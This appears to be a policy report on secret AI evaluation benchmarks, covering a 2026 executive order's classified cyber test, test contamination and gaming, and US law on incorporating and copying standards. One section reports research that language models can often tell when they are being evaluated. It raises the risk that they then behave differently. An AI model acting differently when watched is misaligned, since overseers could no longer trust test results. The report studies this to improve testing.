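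The most secret programme began on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA handles signals intelligence, and CISA helps protect civilian networks. The three also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

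Crossing the threshold does not mean that a model has failed. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order gives developers no right to see the test.

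The benchmark may also change often. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that agencies must both develop and maintain the process, presumably so that it keeps up with new models. It contrasts the process with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would add an independent check without making the test public, though it would not help a developer predict whether its next model will be covered.

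### What officials have built since June

The 60 days ended on August 1, 2026. By then officials had written the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, which the public knows about only because of a lawsuit. On August 4 the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it.

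The White House told developers in August that the pre-release programme would not include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model through it.

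Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that officials were choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies could release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first records released in the case ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted.

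On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 further pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index the government gave Protect Democracy, which describes the records without revealing their contents. The government withheld the seven-page framework for reasons that included national security and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Another 28 records are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government also cited confidential commercial information for these messages, because it had derived the names from companies' customer lists.

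The index is the best public evidence that the programme is in use. The messages about trusted partners are dated from June 25 to September 17, so officials seem to have been treating at least one model as covered more than a month before they finished the framework. The index does not name the model or show whether anyone had run the classified benchmark on it.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary in name only. It cites two cases. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, then launched it broadly in July after the administration approved. These events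 show that the government can influence when a company releases a model, but not that the benchmark drove the decisions, since most of those decisions came before the framework was complete.

### Contamination

A test item loses value when it gets into a model's training data, because the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. The international network advises evaluators to reduce this risk by keeping questions, answers or both private.

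Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems like those in GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that developers often use to test models. They checked that the two sets were similar in human success rates, number of steps and size of the answers. A model that had learned to solve such problems should have done about equally well on both.

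Some models did worse on the new problems, with accuracy falling by up to about 8 percent, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the public problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. Many of the strongest models showed little difference. The study is therefore good evidence that contamination happens, but weaker evidence that it badly distorts the strongest models' scores. Results on arithmetic may also not be a good guide to results on cyberattack or biology tests.

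The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. Training on the pathogen test's requests could make a model look safer than it is, while copying solutions from the internet in a test of hacking skill could make it look more dangerous. A regulator would worry more about the first error, but the second could bring a model under unnecessary scrutiny.

Contamination justifies hiding the test items, their answers and any worked examples in the marking guide that come from the items. It gives no reason to hide the number of attempts, the settings or the threshold, because a model cannot improve its score by memorising, for example, that each request will be sent five times.

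### Fitting to a known test

Developers can also adapt to a test without seeing its questions. AITE keeps its data from developers so that they have less chance to tune systems to a known benchmark, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains. This helps, but it does not stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and keeping the best score.

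*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. On that website, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The users' questions were not known in advance, but testing many variants gave Meta more chances of a high score. The remedy is a rule on the number of entries and the reporting of every result. That rule belongs in the public method because it works better when everyone can check that testers apply it.

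A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study shows an ability that could undermine tests, but not how often models behave differently because they recognise one.

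The risk that a model will learn to recognise a test is one of the few reasons that can justify keeping parts of the method secret, as well as the test items. If a tester always uses the same simulated company network or opening instructions, publishing them could help a developer train a model to recognise the test, even if the items are new every time. The tester might therefore need to withhold the details that make a test look real. The rest of the method could still be public, including the access a developer must provide, the number of runs and the graders' qualifications.

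### Hazardous content

Some test items would be dangerous to publish even if no model ever saw them. A set of 200 well-chosen requests about making a pathogen could show a reader which steps matter, and the correct answers would be more dangerous still. The marking guide may also be hazardous, because it has to describe real help well enough for biologists to recognise it. A cyber test might include software flaws that nobody has fixed.

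Nathaniel Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which researchers anywhere can use. They designed the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, and removed sensitive information before publication. This makes the measurement less direct, since a model could know the background science without being able to guide someone through an attack. Models may also have been trained on the public questions.

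The government classifies more than this reason requires. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail of the cyber benchmark should be classified, but argues that the government could publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the process the NSA Director follows. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model will face review. A threshold such as "completes a simulated attack on a defended network without help" would reveal little about how to carry out the attack. Officials might answer that a precise threshold would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous, or help developers stay just below it. These are reasons to keep some numbers secret, but weak reasons to withhold the whole framework.

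### Commercial value

Good test items are expensive to write, and companies will pay for them. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI received the questions and solutions, except for a group that Epoch AI held back for independent testing. Because the company that pays for test items may also be the one being tested, a regulator would want to know who has seen them.

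AITE offers data owners who contribute a dataset measurements of how leading models perform on it, while keeping the dataset private. Without that protection, an owner of valuable genomic data might not contribute it. The executive order also provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection when developers give the government access to a model, but those terms protect the model, not the test.

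Commercial value can justify keeping more of a protocol secret than the other reasons do. A testing company might want to protect its grading software or the system that runs the model, which are part of the method or the scoring rule. Competitors could copy them if they were published, but publication would not endanger anyone or spoil the measurement. An agency can deal with commercial secrecy more easily than with a dangerous test item, because it can pay the owner, choose another supplier or write its own version of the method.

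## Whether a confidential evaluation could be incorporated

An AI test can be poorly suited to incorporation because its owner charges for it, part of it is secret, or it is out of date. OFR routinely approves texts that cost money. A secret text is much harder to incorporate, since part 51 covers only "published" material and OFR keeps a copy that anyone can ask to read. An outdated text stays binding until the agency replaces it, which may do little harm for a standard on sulfur in natural gas but could make an AI test worthless.

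The table gives the likely outcome for seven documents an agency might want to cite. These verdicts are legal analysis, and OFR or a court could disagree.

| Document | Likely outcome | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A paid ISO/IEC standard | Eligible | Price, which OFR accepts |
| A NIST document | Presumed ineligible for Commerce, probably eligible for another department | NIST is part of Commerce |
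| An open protocol with public items | Eligible | Developers can train on the items |
| A public method with hidden items | Method eligible, items not | The method must define the items well |
| A full protocol shown to developers under a confidentiality agreement | Ineligible as a whole | The text is not published |
| A classified benchmark | Ineligible | Nobody could inspect the copy on file |
| A benchmark revised every few months | Each edition eligible | Each edition needs its own rulemaking |

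### Documents that anyone can obtain

ISO/IEC 42001 meets the conditions easily. Its price is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Members of the public could object to paying, as Mendelson and Strauss did, and OFR would probably give them the same answer it gave in 2014.

The standard's contents are a bigger problem than its price. ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, and each organisation decides which ones suit its risks and justifies leaving out the rest. A rule that only required developers to comply with the standard would give them some freedom to choose their own obligations.

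Courts have refused to enforce vague incorporations. In *Appalachian Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1977), 58 electric utilities challenged EPA rules on the structures that draw cooling water into power plants. The rules directed permit officials to consider the "information" in a 273-page EPA report. EPA had not printed the report in the Federal Register or obtained the Director's approval to incorporate it. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also found that nobody could tell which parts of the report mattered. It had eight pages of references, some to documents that people could not get, and a 39-page bibliography. The judges wrote that an incorporation must let readers "easily and certainly ascertain the conditions" that bind them. They held that the rules could not impose obligations on the utilities.

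A rule that cited the whole of NIST AI 800-2 would have a similar weakness. The draft recommends practices to people who run benchmarks, and a developer could not tell which recommendations had become compulsory. The agency would have to list the compulsory ones or rewrite them as requirements in its own rule.

The Commerce Department would also face the presumption against incorporating an agency's own publications, because NIST is part of it. This would matter little in practice, since Commerce could print the parts it needed in the CFR.

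A department other than Commerce would probably have less trouble incorporating a NIST document. OFR's 2018 handbook applied the presumption to documents from any federal agency, but the Defense Department's 2024 cybersecurity rule for contractors still incorporated several NIST publications. If Commerce wrote a rule on frontier models and the Energy Department later wrote one for models used in its laboratories, the Energy Department might be able to incorporate a NIST document that Commerce had to print in its own rule.

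An agency could also incorporate an open protocol together with its test items, such as METR's protocol and the tasks METR has released in full. It would need to give OFR a fixed copy. This is the easiest kind of AI test to make into law, but also one of the weakest, since developers could train on every item. The agency would have to explain why scores on published items were still good evidence of safety. If it had no good explanation, a court could strike down the rule as arbitrary.

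### A public method with hidden items

For the pathogen test, the agency could print the threshold in its rule, incorporate the method and the scoring rule, and keep the 200 requests secret. Whether this would be lawful depends on what the rule requires of the developer.

Suppose the rule limits how often a model may give real help across all requests of a certain kind. The 200 requests are then a sample that the tester uses to estimate that rate, much like the fuel samples from a gas turbine, and the developer can know its whole obligation without seeing the requests. For this to work, the method has to specify the wider population of requests, including the kinds of pathogen, the stages of making one and the skill of the imagined user. It also has to specify who writes the requests, how the tester draws 200 of them and how much sampling error the agency will accept.

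If the method specified only that biologists would write "dangerous requests", the hidden list of requests would determine what the model had to refuse. Two careful laboratories could write lists of very different difficulty, so the same model could pass one and fail the other. Part of the legal requirement would then be in an unpublished document.

The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002). EPA used to have manufacturers drive prototypes over a 50,000-mile course to check whether a car's emission controls would last. In 1999 it dropped that test and told each manufacturer to propose its own, which EPA would approve in private. The court threw out the programme because the Clean Air Act required EPA to establish its test methods "by regulation", and EPA had published only criteria for developing tests later. The court would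 have been more deferential if EPA had published a vaguely worded test, though it accepted that a vague test can be hard to distinguish from criteria for developing one.

An agency that keeps its test items hidden should therefore publish a test that specifies everything except those items. A rule that only told a laboratory to devise a suitable test would be closer to EPA's mistake. However, the ruling depended on the words "by regulation", so it would not settle the question under a statute that let an agency choose AI tests in some other way.

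A public method would also have to mention the hidden test items, and people in aviation have disagreed about the legal effect of such a mention. The FAA, the federal aviation safety regulator, issues orders called airworthiness directives that often incorporate a manufacturer's service bulletin. *FAA Policy Jeopardizes AD Compliance*, by ARSA, a trade association for aircraft repair stations, gives the example of a directive that cites a bulletin, which refers to a manual, which refers to another manual. ARSA objected to an FAA legal interpretation of these further documents because it left repair stations to guess what they had to follow. OFR approves only the document that an agency cites directly, so test items that the method merely mentions would not become part of the rule.

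### The argument from a small regulated class

An agency might instead try to incorporate the entire protocol, including the 200 requests, and show it only to covered developers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The best argument for this has four premises:

1. The rule binds only the few developers whose models cross the compute threshold.
2. The "class of persons affected" means those who must comply with the rule.
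3. Every covered developer can read the whole protocol for free after signing the agreement.
4. A text that everyone in the class can read is reasonably available to that class.

If these premises are all true, the protocol meets the statute's availability condition even though the public never sees it. The second has some support, since OFR has accepted that reading as possible.

There is also some precedent for incorporating documents with very few readers. An FAA directive from July 2023 requires aircraft owners to use a service bulletin that MHI RJ, a company that supports regional jets, had issued two months earlier. According to ARSA, such documents are often unavailable to people with no relationship to the manufacturer, so some of those affected cannot comment on them properly.

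However, a document can be hard to get without being confidential. The FAA must keep a copy of each incorporated bulletin for public inspection. In comments on a 2007 FAA directive, a parts makers' association argued that a private service document becomes public once an agency incorporates it.

Even if all four premises are true, part 51 separately requires the material to be published, and a protocol shown only to people who promise to keep it secret is not published in any ordinary sense. The agency could argue that "published" describes only "data" in the list of eligible material, which begins "published data, criteria, standards". But the 1967 incorporation rules ended almost the same list with "or other published information", which implies that everything before it had to be published too. The requirement comes from OFR's rules, not the statute, so OFR could change it, but it would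 have to do so openly and take comments.

A visitor could write down all 200 requests from OFR's inspection copy in an afternoon, and Part 51 has no obvious provision for sealed copies.

A company planning its first training run above 10^26 operations needs to know about the test before it chooses its training data. Getting the protocol only after crossing that threshold would be too late to help much. The agency could offer the protocol to any company with a credible plan for such a run, including foreign companies, but each extra reader would make a leak more likely.

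The agreement protects the test requests from terrorists and competitors, but it gives them to the companies being tested, which could cheat by training on them. The agreement could forbid such training or limit access to a separate team, but the agency would still have to trust the developers or inspect their training data.

**Auditors and suppliers.** Ethyl, the company that sued over the car tests, made fuel additives and was not one of the manufacturers that had to propose tests. It wanted to know how EPA tested cars so that it could design better products. The court let Ethyl sue because being denied information can count as an injury if a statute requires its disclosure and the information would help the person seeking it. A company that audits AI developers, or sells them software to filter dangerous requests, could make a similar claim. The ruling was about who can sue under the Clean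 Air Act and did not define the "class of persons affected", but it weakens the argument that only regulated companies have a legal interest in a test.

If a confidential protocol left out a whole family of pathogens, the people the rule protects would be unable to notice. Developers would be the only outsiders able to see the omission, and they would have little reason to complain.

An agency generally has to let people criticise the documents it relies on in making a rule. In American Radio Relay League v. FCC (2008), the D.C. Circuit held that the Federal Communications Commission broke this duty by publishing only redacted versions of staff studies it had relied on.

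The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, proposed in *ESBWR Design Certification* (2014) to make confidential documents binding as part of its approval of a reactor designed by GE-Hitachi. The company prepared a public version of each document. Anyone who found the public version inadequate could apply to see the full text, and a successful applicant would get extra time to comment on matters that required the full text. An agency regulating AI could let qualified biologists review the pathogen requests in a similar way. But nobody commented on the reactor proposal, so it does not show whether outside reviewers would find mistakes.

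The reactor rule is also the closest precedent for making a confidential text binding. Its final version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor Design Certification* (2014), had 70 supporting documents. The Commission obtained the Director's approval to incorporate the 20 that were fully public. The other 50 contained trade secrets or security information. The Commission did not list them as approved for incorporation, but said it regarded them as requirements for any company that applied for a licence to build the reactor.

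The Commission's choice suggests that its lawyers did not expect the Director to approve confidential texts. The Director would probably not approve the full pathogen protocol under the current rules either. An agency could incorporate an edition without the requests, but that would amount to publishing the method and keeping the test items confidential.

### Enforcing an unpublished test through actual notice

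Section 552(a)(1) does not protect a person who had "actual and timely notice" of an unpublished requirement. Actual notice gives an agency a second way to bind companies to a confidential document, and it is probably the best explanation of how the 50 reactor documents could bind anyone. A company that uses the reactor design has to include the confidential information in its own application, so it cannot claim not to know the terms. An agency could similarly deliver the pathogen protocol to each covered developer and get a signed receipt.

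In the cooling-water case, the Fourth Circuit accepted the principle that a person with actual notice of an unpublished rule is bound by it, citing a 1970 decision by a federal court in Illinois. The Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (1998), which summarises the case law, states the same principle.

EPA lost because it had not shown that the utilities had this notice. It argued that they knew of the report, which anyone could read and copy at EPA's information office when the agency published the rules. The judges replied that this showed only that the utilities could have found out what was in the report. Without the Director's approval, the agency has to prove that the person knew the terms.

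An AI agency would therefore need to send each developer the full text, mark the compulsory parts, and repeat this whenever the text changed. An invitation to a reading room would not be enough. The agency would also have to decide when notice is "timely". A developer that received the protocol a week before releasing a model could argue that this was too late to retrain it, even though the legal duty applied only at release.

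Another limit of the clause is that notice binds only those who have it, so a rule could bind five developers but not a sixth that the agency had overlooked. The clause would be especially hard to use against people who modify open-weight models, since the agency may not know who they are.

The agency would also still have a duty to publish. The Federal Register Act requires agencies to publish documents of "general applicability and legal effect", which include any document that prescribes a penalty. An agency could not avoid the Act by arguing that only five companies were covered. Those companies might still have to obey an unpublished document, because the Act has its own exception for people with actual knowledge. But the agency would be ignoring a legal duty, which would be hard to defend in court.

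Actual notice does not replace rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can skip the Federal Register notice of a proposed rule if it names the people subject to the rule and they are personally served or otherwise have actual notice. But the agency must still let "interested persons" participate, and it must explain the basis of the final rule. If the pathogen protocol imposed new duties and the agency skipped these steps without a valid exception, a developer could challenge the protocol even after signing for a copy.

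In the emissions case, the D.C. Circuit rejected the usual arguments against open rulemaking. Each car manufacturer knew its own test, since it had proposed the test and EPA had approved it. EPA argued that making rules for tests it approved one model year at a time would be burdensome, and that open proceedings would expose confidential business information. The court answered that Congress had already accepted the inconvenience, and that the Clean Air Act had a separate provision for protecting trade secrets. It called replacing the whole public process because some of the information was confidential "a complete non sequitur". EPA could approve different tests for different cars, as long as it did so by regulation.

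An agency could still use actual notice for the confidential details of a public rule. It would take comments on the method, scoring rule and threshold, let vetted outsiders review the rest, and then serve the confidential part on each developer. This is roughly what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for a reactor design. But a company that dislikes the confidential terms can choose another reactor design, while an AI developer covered by a mandatory test would have no such choice, so a court might demand more from the agency.

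### A classified benchmark

The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 could not meet part 51 in its present form. It is unpublished, the public could not read a copy at OFR, and the agency could not summarise it in much detail. Declassifying the method would solve part of the problem, as it would for any other protocol with hidden items.

Freedom of information law gives the government an argument for enforcing a secret test without incorporating it. The Department of Justice's *Proactive Disclosures*, a chapter of its guide to the Freedom of Information Act, maintains that the Act's nine exemptions also apply to material that agencies would otherwise have to publish. One exemption covers properly classified information. On that view, an agency could keep a properly classified benchmark out of the Federal Register without violating section 552(a)(1). It could then argue that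 the benchmark was never "required to be published", so the Act's protection for people without notice did not apply.

Taken literally, this would let an agency penalise a company for breaking a rule that nobody at the company had seen. A court would probably resist that result, because constitutional due process generally requires the government to give fair warning of what it will punish.

The agency would be safer showing the benchmark to the company's employees with security clearances and relying on actual notice. But the executives responsible for compliance might not be allowed to read the requirement, and the company's lawyers would need clearances to challenge it. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules involving a military or foreign affairs function from notice and comment, but the government would have to show that a test of commercial models qualified.

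The White House's August meeting with developers would probably not count as notice of the benchmark's terms. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, officials would have to show that each company knew the terms it had to meet. The question is hypothetical for now because the programme is formally voluntary.

### When a test changes faster than the rule

Approval covers a single edition, so an agency that incorporates a benchmark is committed to that version until it makes another rule. A newer version can come out even before the rule is final. NIST released Revision 3 of Special Publication 800-171 in May 2024, after the Defense Department had proposed its contractor rule, but the final rule, published that October, incorporated Revision 2.

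AI tests can become outdated much faster. Suppose an agency incorporates the first edition of the pathogen test, including its 200 requests, on March 1, 2027. The requests leak on June 1. Biologists spend the summer writing 200 new ones, and on September 1 the agency proposes to adopt the second edition.

Judging by two recent rules, the rest might take more than a year. EPA's turbine rule took 13 months from proposal to final rule. In July 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to certify a small reactor designed by NuScale. It published the final rule in January 2023 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2023), and the rule took effect on February 21.

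The GE-Hitachi reactor took much longer, partly because of a problem that could also affect an AI test. The Commission proposed the rule in March 2011. While reviewing another plant, Commission staff found errors in the method for calculating pressure loads on the steam dryer, a component inside the reactor vessel. In January 2012 they told GE-Hitachi that the rulemaking was on hold. The company replaced the reports and issued a new edition of the design document. In May 2014 the Commission reopened the comment period for 30 days to cover the changes, and it published the final rule that October.

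| If the second edition went as fast as | It would take effect in | Months after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The reopened part of the GE-Hitachi rule | March 2028 | 9 |
| EPA's turbine rule | October 2028 | 16 |
| The NuScale rule | April 2029 | 22 |
| The whole GE-Hitachi rule | April 2031 | 46 |

These rules were more complicated than a change of test items would be, so the shorter times are probably a better guide. But even at the shortest, developers could legally pass for nine months by training on the leaked requests. The agency could stop enforcing the old edition, but it could not require anyone to take the new one until the second rule was in force.

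If the laboratory revised the benchmark every three months and the agency took as long to adopt it as the turbine rule took, four newer editions would exist by the time an edition became binding.

A test can become outdated without leaking. If biologists find a new way to make a pathogen and the requests in the pathogen test do not cover it, passing no longer means much. If every model passes, developers may simply have met the safety standard, in which case the agency would have no reason to change the test. But a test of dangerous capabilities becomes outdated once every new model can complete its hardest task, because the agency can no longer use the result to identify which models need closer attention.

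An agency can act faster by skipping notice and comment if it has "good cause", an exception that courts interpret narrowly. The FAA does this for urgent aircraft defects. A sudden leak of dangerous material might qualify, but a predictable need for new questions probably would not, since the agency could have planned for it. Congress could also authorise automatic updates, as it did for children's products, but ASTM's revisions there still become mandatory only after 180 days.

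Keeping the test requests out of the incorporated text avoids much of the delay. The laboratory could replace leaked requests with new ones from the population described in the method without changing the rule. The agency would need another rulemaking only to change the method, for example if testers found a better way to get a model to show what it can do. The agency could leave room for such changes by writing the method in general terms. But if the method were too general, developers could not tell what it required, which is the defect that made EPA's cooling-water rules unenforceable.

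## Who may copy a standard once it is law

EPA can require turbine owners to measure sulfur with ASTM D5504-20 while ASTM continues to sell the method. If a volunteer scans a copy and posts it on a free website, copyright law determines whether ASTM can make the volunteer take it down, and OFR's approval does not. Copyright law gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy and sell it.

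The volunteer could argue that the standard lost its copyright when it became law. If that is right, anyone may copy it for any purpose, including to sell it. The volunteer could also claim fair use. The copyright would then still exist, but a court could excuse the volunteer's copying after weighing four factors in the Copyright Act. A fair use ruling for a volunteer might not help a company that sells copies.

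Federal appeals courts have given conflicting answers on whether incorporating a standard into law ends its copyright. They have agreed more about fair use, and most of the recent decisions have gone against the standards bodies.

### Whether incorporation ends the copyright

A federal statute denies copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their jobs. Under the government edicts doctrine, which courts developed in the nineteenth century, nobody can hold copyright in what judges and legislators write in their official duties. Copyright also doesn't cover facts or ideas. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, courts say that the wording "merges" with the idea and refuse to protect either. D5504-20 does not obviously fit any of these rules, because private experts wrote it before EPA cited it, so the volunteer has to argue that government adoption changes a private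 text's status.

The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, gave that argument some support in 1980. A private group, Building Officials and Code Administrators International (BOCA), had licensed its model building code to Massachusetts, which adopted much of it. BOCA then sold the result as the state's building code and sued a competitor that published its own edition. The trial court ordered the competitor to stop, but the First Circuit reversed. It reasoned that due process requires people to have notice of the law. This reasoning suggested that anyone could copy the adopted code, but the court did not rule definitively because the case was at an early stage.

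The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002). Two small Texas towns had adopted the Southern Building Code Congress's model codes. Peter Veeck, who ran a non-commercial website about the region, posted them as the towns' law. All the court's judges heard the case together, and the majority held that the codes entered the public domain when they became law. It gave two reasons:

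- The government edicts doctrine covers the law itself, whoever drafted it.
- Once a town enacts a code, the text is a fact about what the law is, and nobody can state that fact accurately in other words. The wording therefore merges with the fact.

Six judges dissented.

The majority limited its ruling to model codes that a government adopts wholesale. The Southern Building Code Congress had written its code for governments to enact and promoted it for that purpose. The judges distinguished this from a law that refers to an outside standard, which someone wrote for other reasons and which people would use anyway. In their view, such a reference does not turn the copyrighted standard into law.

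Using that distinction, the Fifth Circuit declined to follow two earlier rulings for copyright owners. In *CCC Information Services v. Maclean Hunter Market Reports* (1994), the Second Circuit held that the Red Book, a guide to used car prices, kept its copyright even though some states used it to set minimum insurance payouts. The court warned that ending the copyright would raise problems under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. It also suggested that fair use might permit some non-commercial copying.

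The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reached a similar result in *Practice Management Information Corp. v. American Medical Association* (1997). Federal health programmes required doctors to bill with the American Medical Association's numerical codes for medical procedures, and a publisher of medical books argued that this requirement had ended the copyright. The court disagreed. It noted warnings from non-profit organisations that they could not keep writing such standards without copyright, and it saw no evidence that anyone had trouble getting the codes. That reasoning might not protect an owner who kept an incorporated text from the public.

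D5504-20 looks more like the Red Book than a building code. Gas laboratories would need a method for measuring sulfur even if EPA had no turbine rule, and ASTM did not write it as draft legislation. But the method contains instructions that a turbine owner may have to follow exactly, which is less true of a price guide. The volunteer would have a plausible argument in Texas, but it might not succeed.

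### The author test in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*

The Supreme Court has never decided whether an incorporated standard keeps its copyright. It came closest in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), which concerned the annotations in Georgia's official code. These summarise court decisions and explain the statutes but have no legal force. The legal publisher LexisNexis drafted them under an agreement with a state commission, which claimed the copyright. The commission sued after the non-profit Public.Resource.Org posted the annotated code online.

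The Court held, five to four, that the annotations had no copyright. Under Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, the government edicts doctrine depends on who the author is, not on whether the work is binding. The commission was an arm of the legislature, and the agreement made it the legal author of what LexisNexis had drafted, so the doctrine applied to the annotations.

Both sides in the standards dispute claim support from this opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Public-access groups cite its principle that "no one can own the law" and argue that incorporation turns a private standard into a government edict. Standards bodies answer that ASTM is neither a judge nor a legislator, and that the Court said the doctrine does not apply to private parties without authority to make law.

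The standards bodies interpret the test better. Every later decision that addressed the point, up to 2025, held that the government edicts doctrine did not cover privately written standards. But the Supreme Court was not considering a private text that a government had later adopted, and it did not discuss the Fifth Circuit's argument about merger. The Fifth Circuit still follows *Veeck*. In 2024 it ruled on a suit by the Canadian Standards Association against Gordon Knight, who had moved to Texas after losing a copyright case in Canada over a rival edition of the country's electrical code. It held that Canadian law determined who owned the copyright, which was valid, but that American law determined whether Knight had infringed it in the United States, and under *Veeck* he had not.

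A federal trial court in New York tried to reconcile the older cases in a dispute between the International Code Council, which writes model building codes, and UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online. The suit involved 40 model codes. The judge asked whether each had "become the law", using five considerations:

- whether the author intended or encouraged governments to adopt it;
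- whether it governs public conduct comprehensively;
- whether it expressly regulates a broad area of private activity;
- whether it sets penalties for violations;
- whether the copier published it as law, instead of as a private model.

The judge concluded, partly on fair use grounds, that the Council could not stop UpCodes from posting codes as governments had adopted them. But UpCodes might have infringed copyright where it mixed enacted text with parts of the model codes that no government had adopted. D5504-20 would be a weak candidate for the public domain under this list, because it sets no penalties of its own and regulates no one until an agency cites it.

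Some judges have also hesitated to rule that incorporation ends copyright, because standards bodies might then demand compensation for the taking of their property, at taxpayers' expense. Other judges have replied that standards bodies cannot complain of a seizure when they urge governments to adopt their work. No court appears to have decided a claim for such compensation. Standards bodies have a reason not to bring one, since they would have to argue that they had lost the copyrights they are defending in other cases.

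### The four factors of fair use

A court that leaves the copyright in place can still rule for the person who copied. Under the Copyright Act it considers:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with factual works getting less protection than novels or songs;
3. how much of the work the person copied, compared with the whole;
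4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. Under the first factor, they often describe a use as "transformative" if it has a different purpose from the original. The person who copied must prove fair use.

The D.C. Circuit applied these factors in a case that lasted a decade. Public.Resource.Org had put thousands of technical standards online for free download. ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and another standards body sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013, and in 2017 the trial court ordered it to stop.

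The D.C. Circuit reversed in 2018. Some incorporated standards create legal duties and others are only references, so the judges considered it risky to make one constitutional ruling for all of them. They took what they called a "narrower approach" and sent the case back for a closer look at fair use. In 2022 the trial court examined 217 standards and found that Public.Resource.Org could post 184 of them in full, including every standard that a government had incorporated word for word. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in September 2023.

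**Purpose.** The court found that the standards bodies publish to spread good engineering practice, while Public.Resource.Org publishes a free collection of the law. This finding was supported by the fact that Public.Resource.Org posted editions the standards bodies had replaced or withdrawn, which are of little use as engineering advice but are still binding where a rule cites them. Public.Resource.Org was also a non-profit organisation.

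**Nature of the work.** Technical standards are mostly factual, and in the court's view, having the force of law put them "at the outer edge of copyright's protective purposes".

Copying a whole work usually counts against fair use, but the court held that it was reasonable here. If an agency gives legal effect to an entire standard, anyone publishing the law has to copy all of it. In 2018 the court had suggested that copying only the legally significant parts would make a stronger case for fair use. In 2023 it explained that background and explanatory passages can also help readers understand their duties.

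The court concluded that the effect on the market did not tip the balance either way. It accepted that free copies would probably reduce demand. But Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for years, ASTM's sales had risen over that period, and the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis showing harm. The judges also counted the public benefit of free access to the law.

The ruling covers "non-commercial dissemination" of standards as governments have incorporated them, so it leaves open whether a company may distribute them commercially.

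### A commercial website

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took up that question on April 7, 2026, in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* The case concerned ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium used in construction, which UpCodes had begun posting without a licence in April 2024. Anyone who opens a free account can read and copy them. UpCodes earns money from a subscription that adds bookmarks, annotation, automation and AI tools.

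The standards had become law indirectly, through Philadelphia's adoption of the 2018 International Building Code, which cites all ten. ASTM argued that this should make a difference, but the court said that ASTM had not explained why. The court's approach is broader than OFR's practice for federal rules, where approval covers only the document that an agency cites directly.

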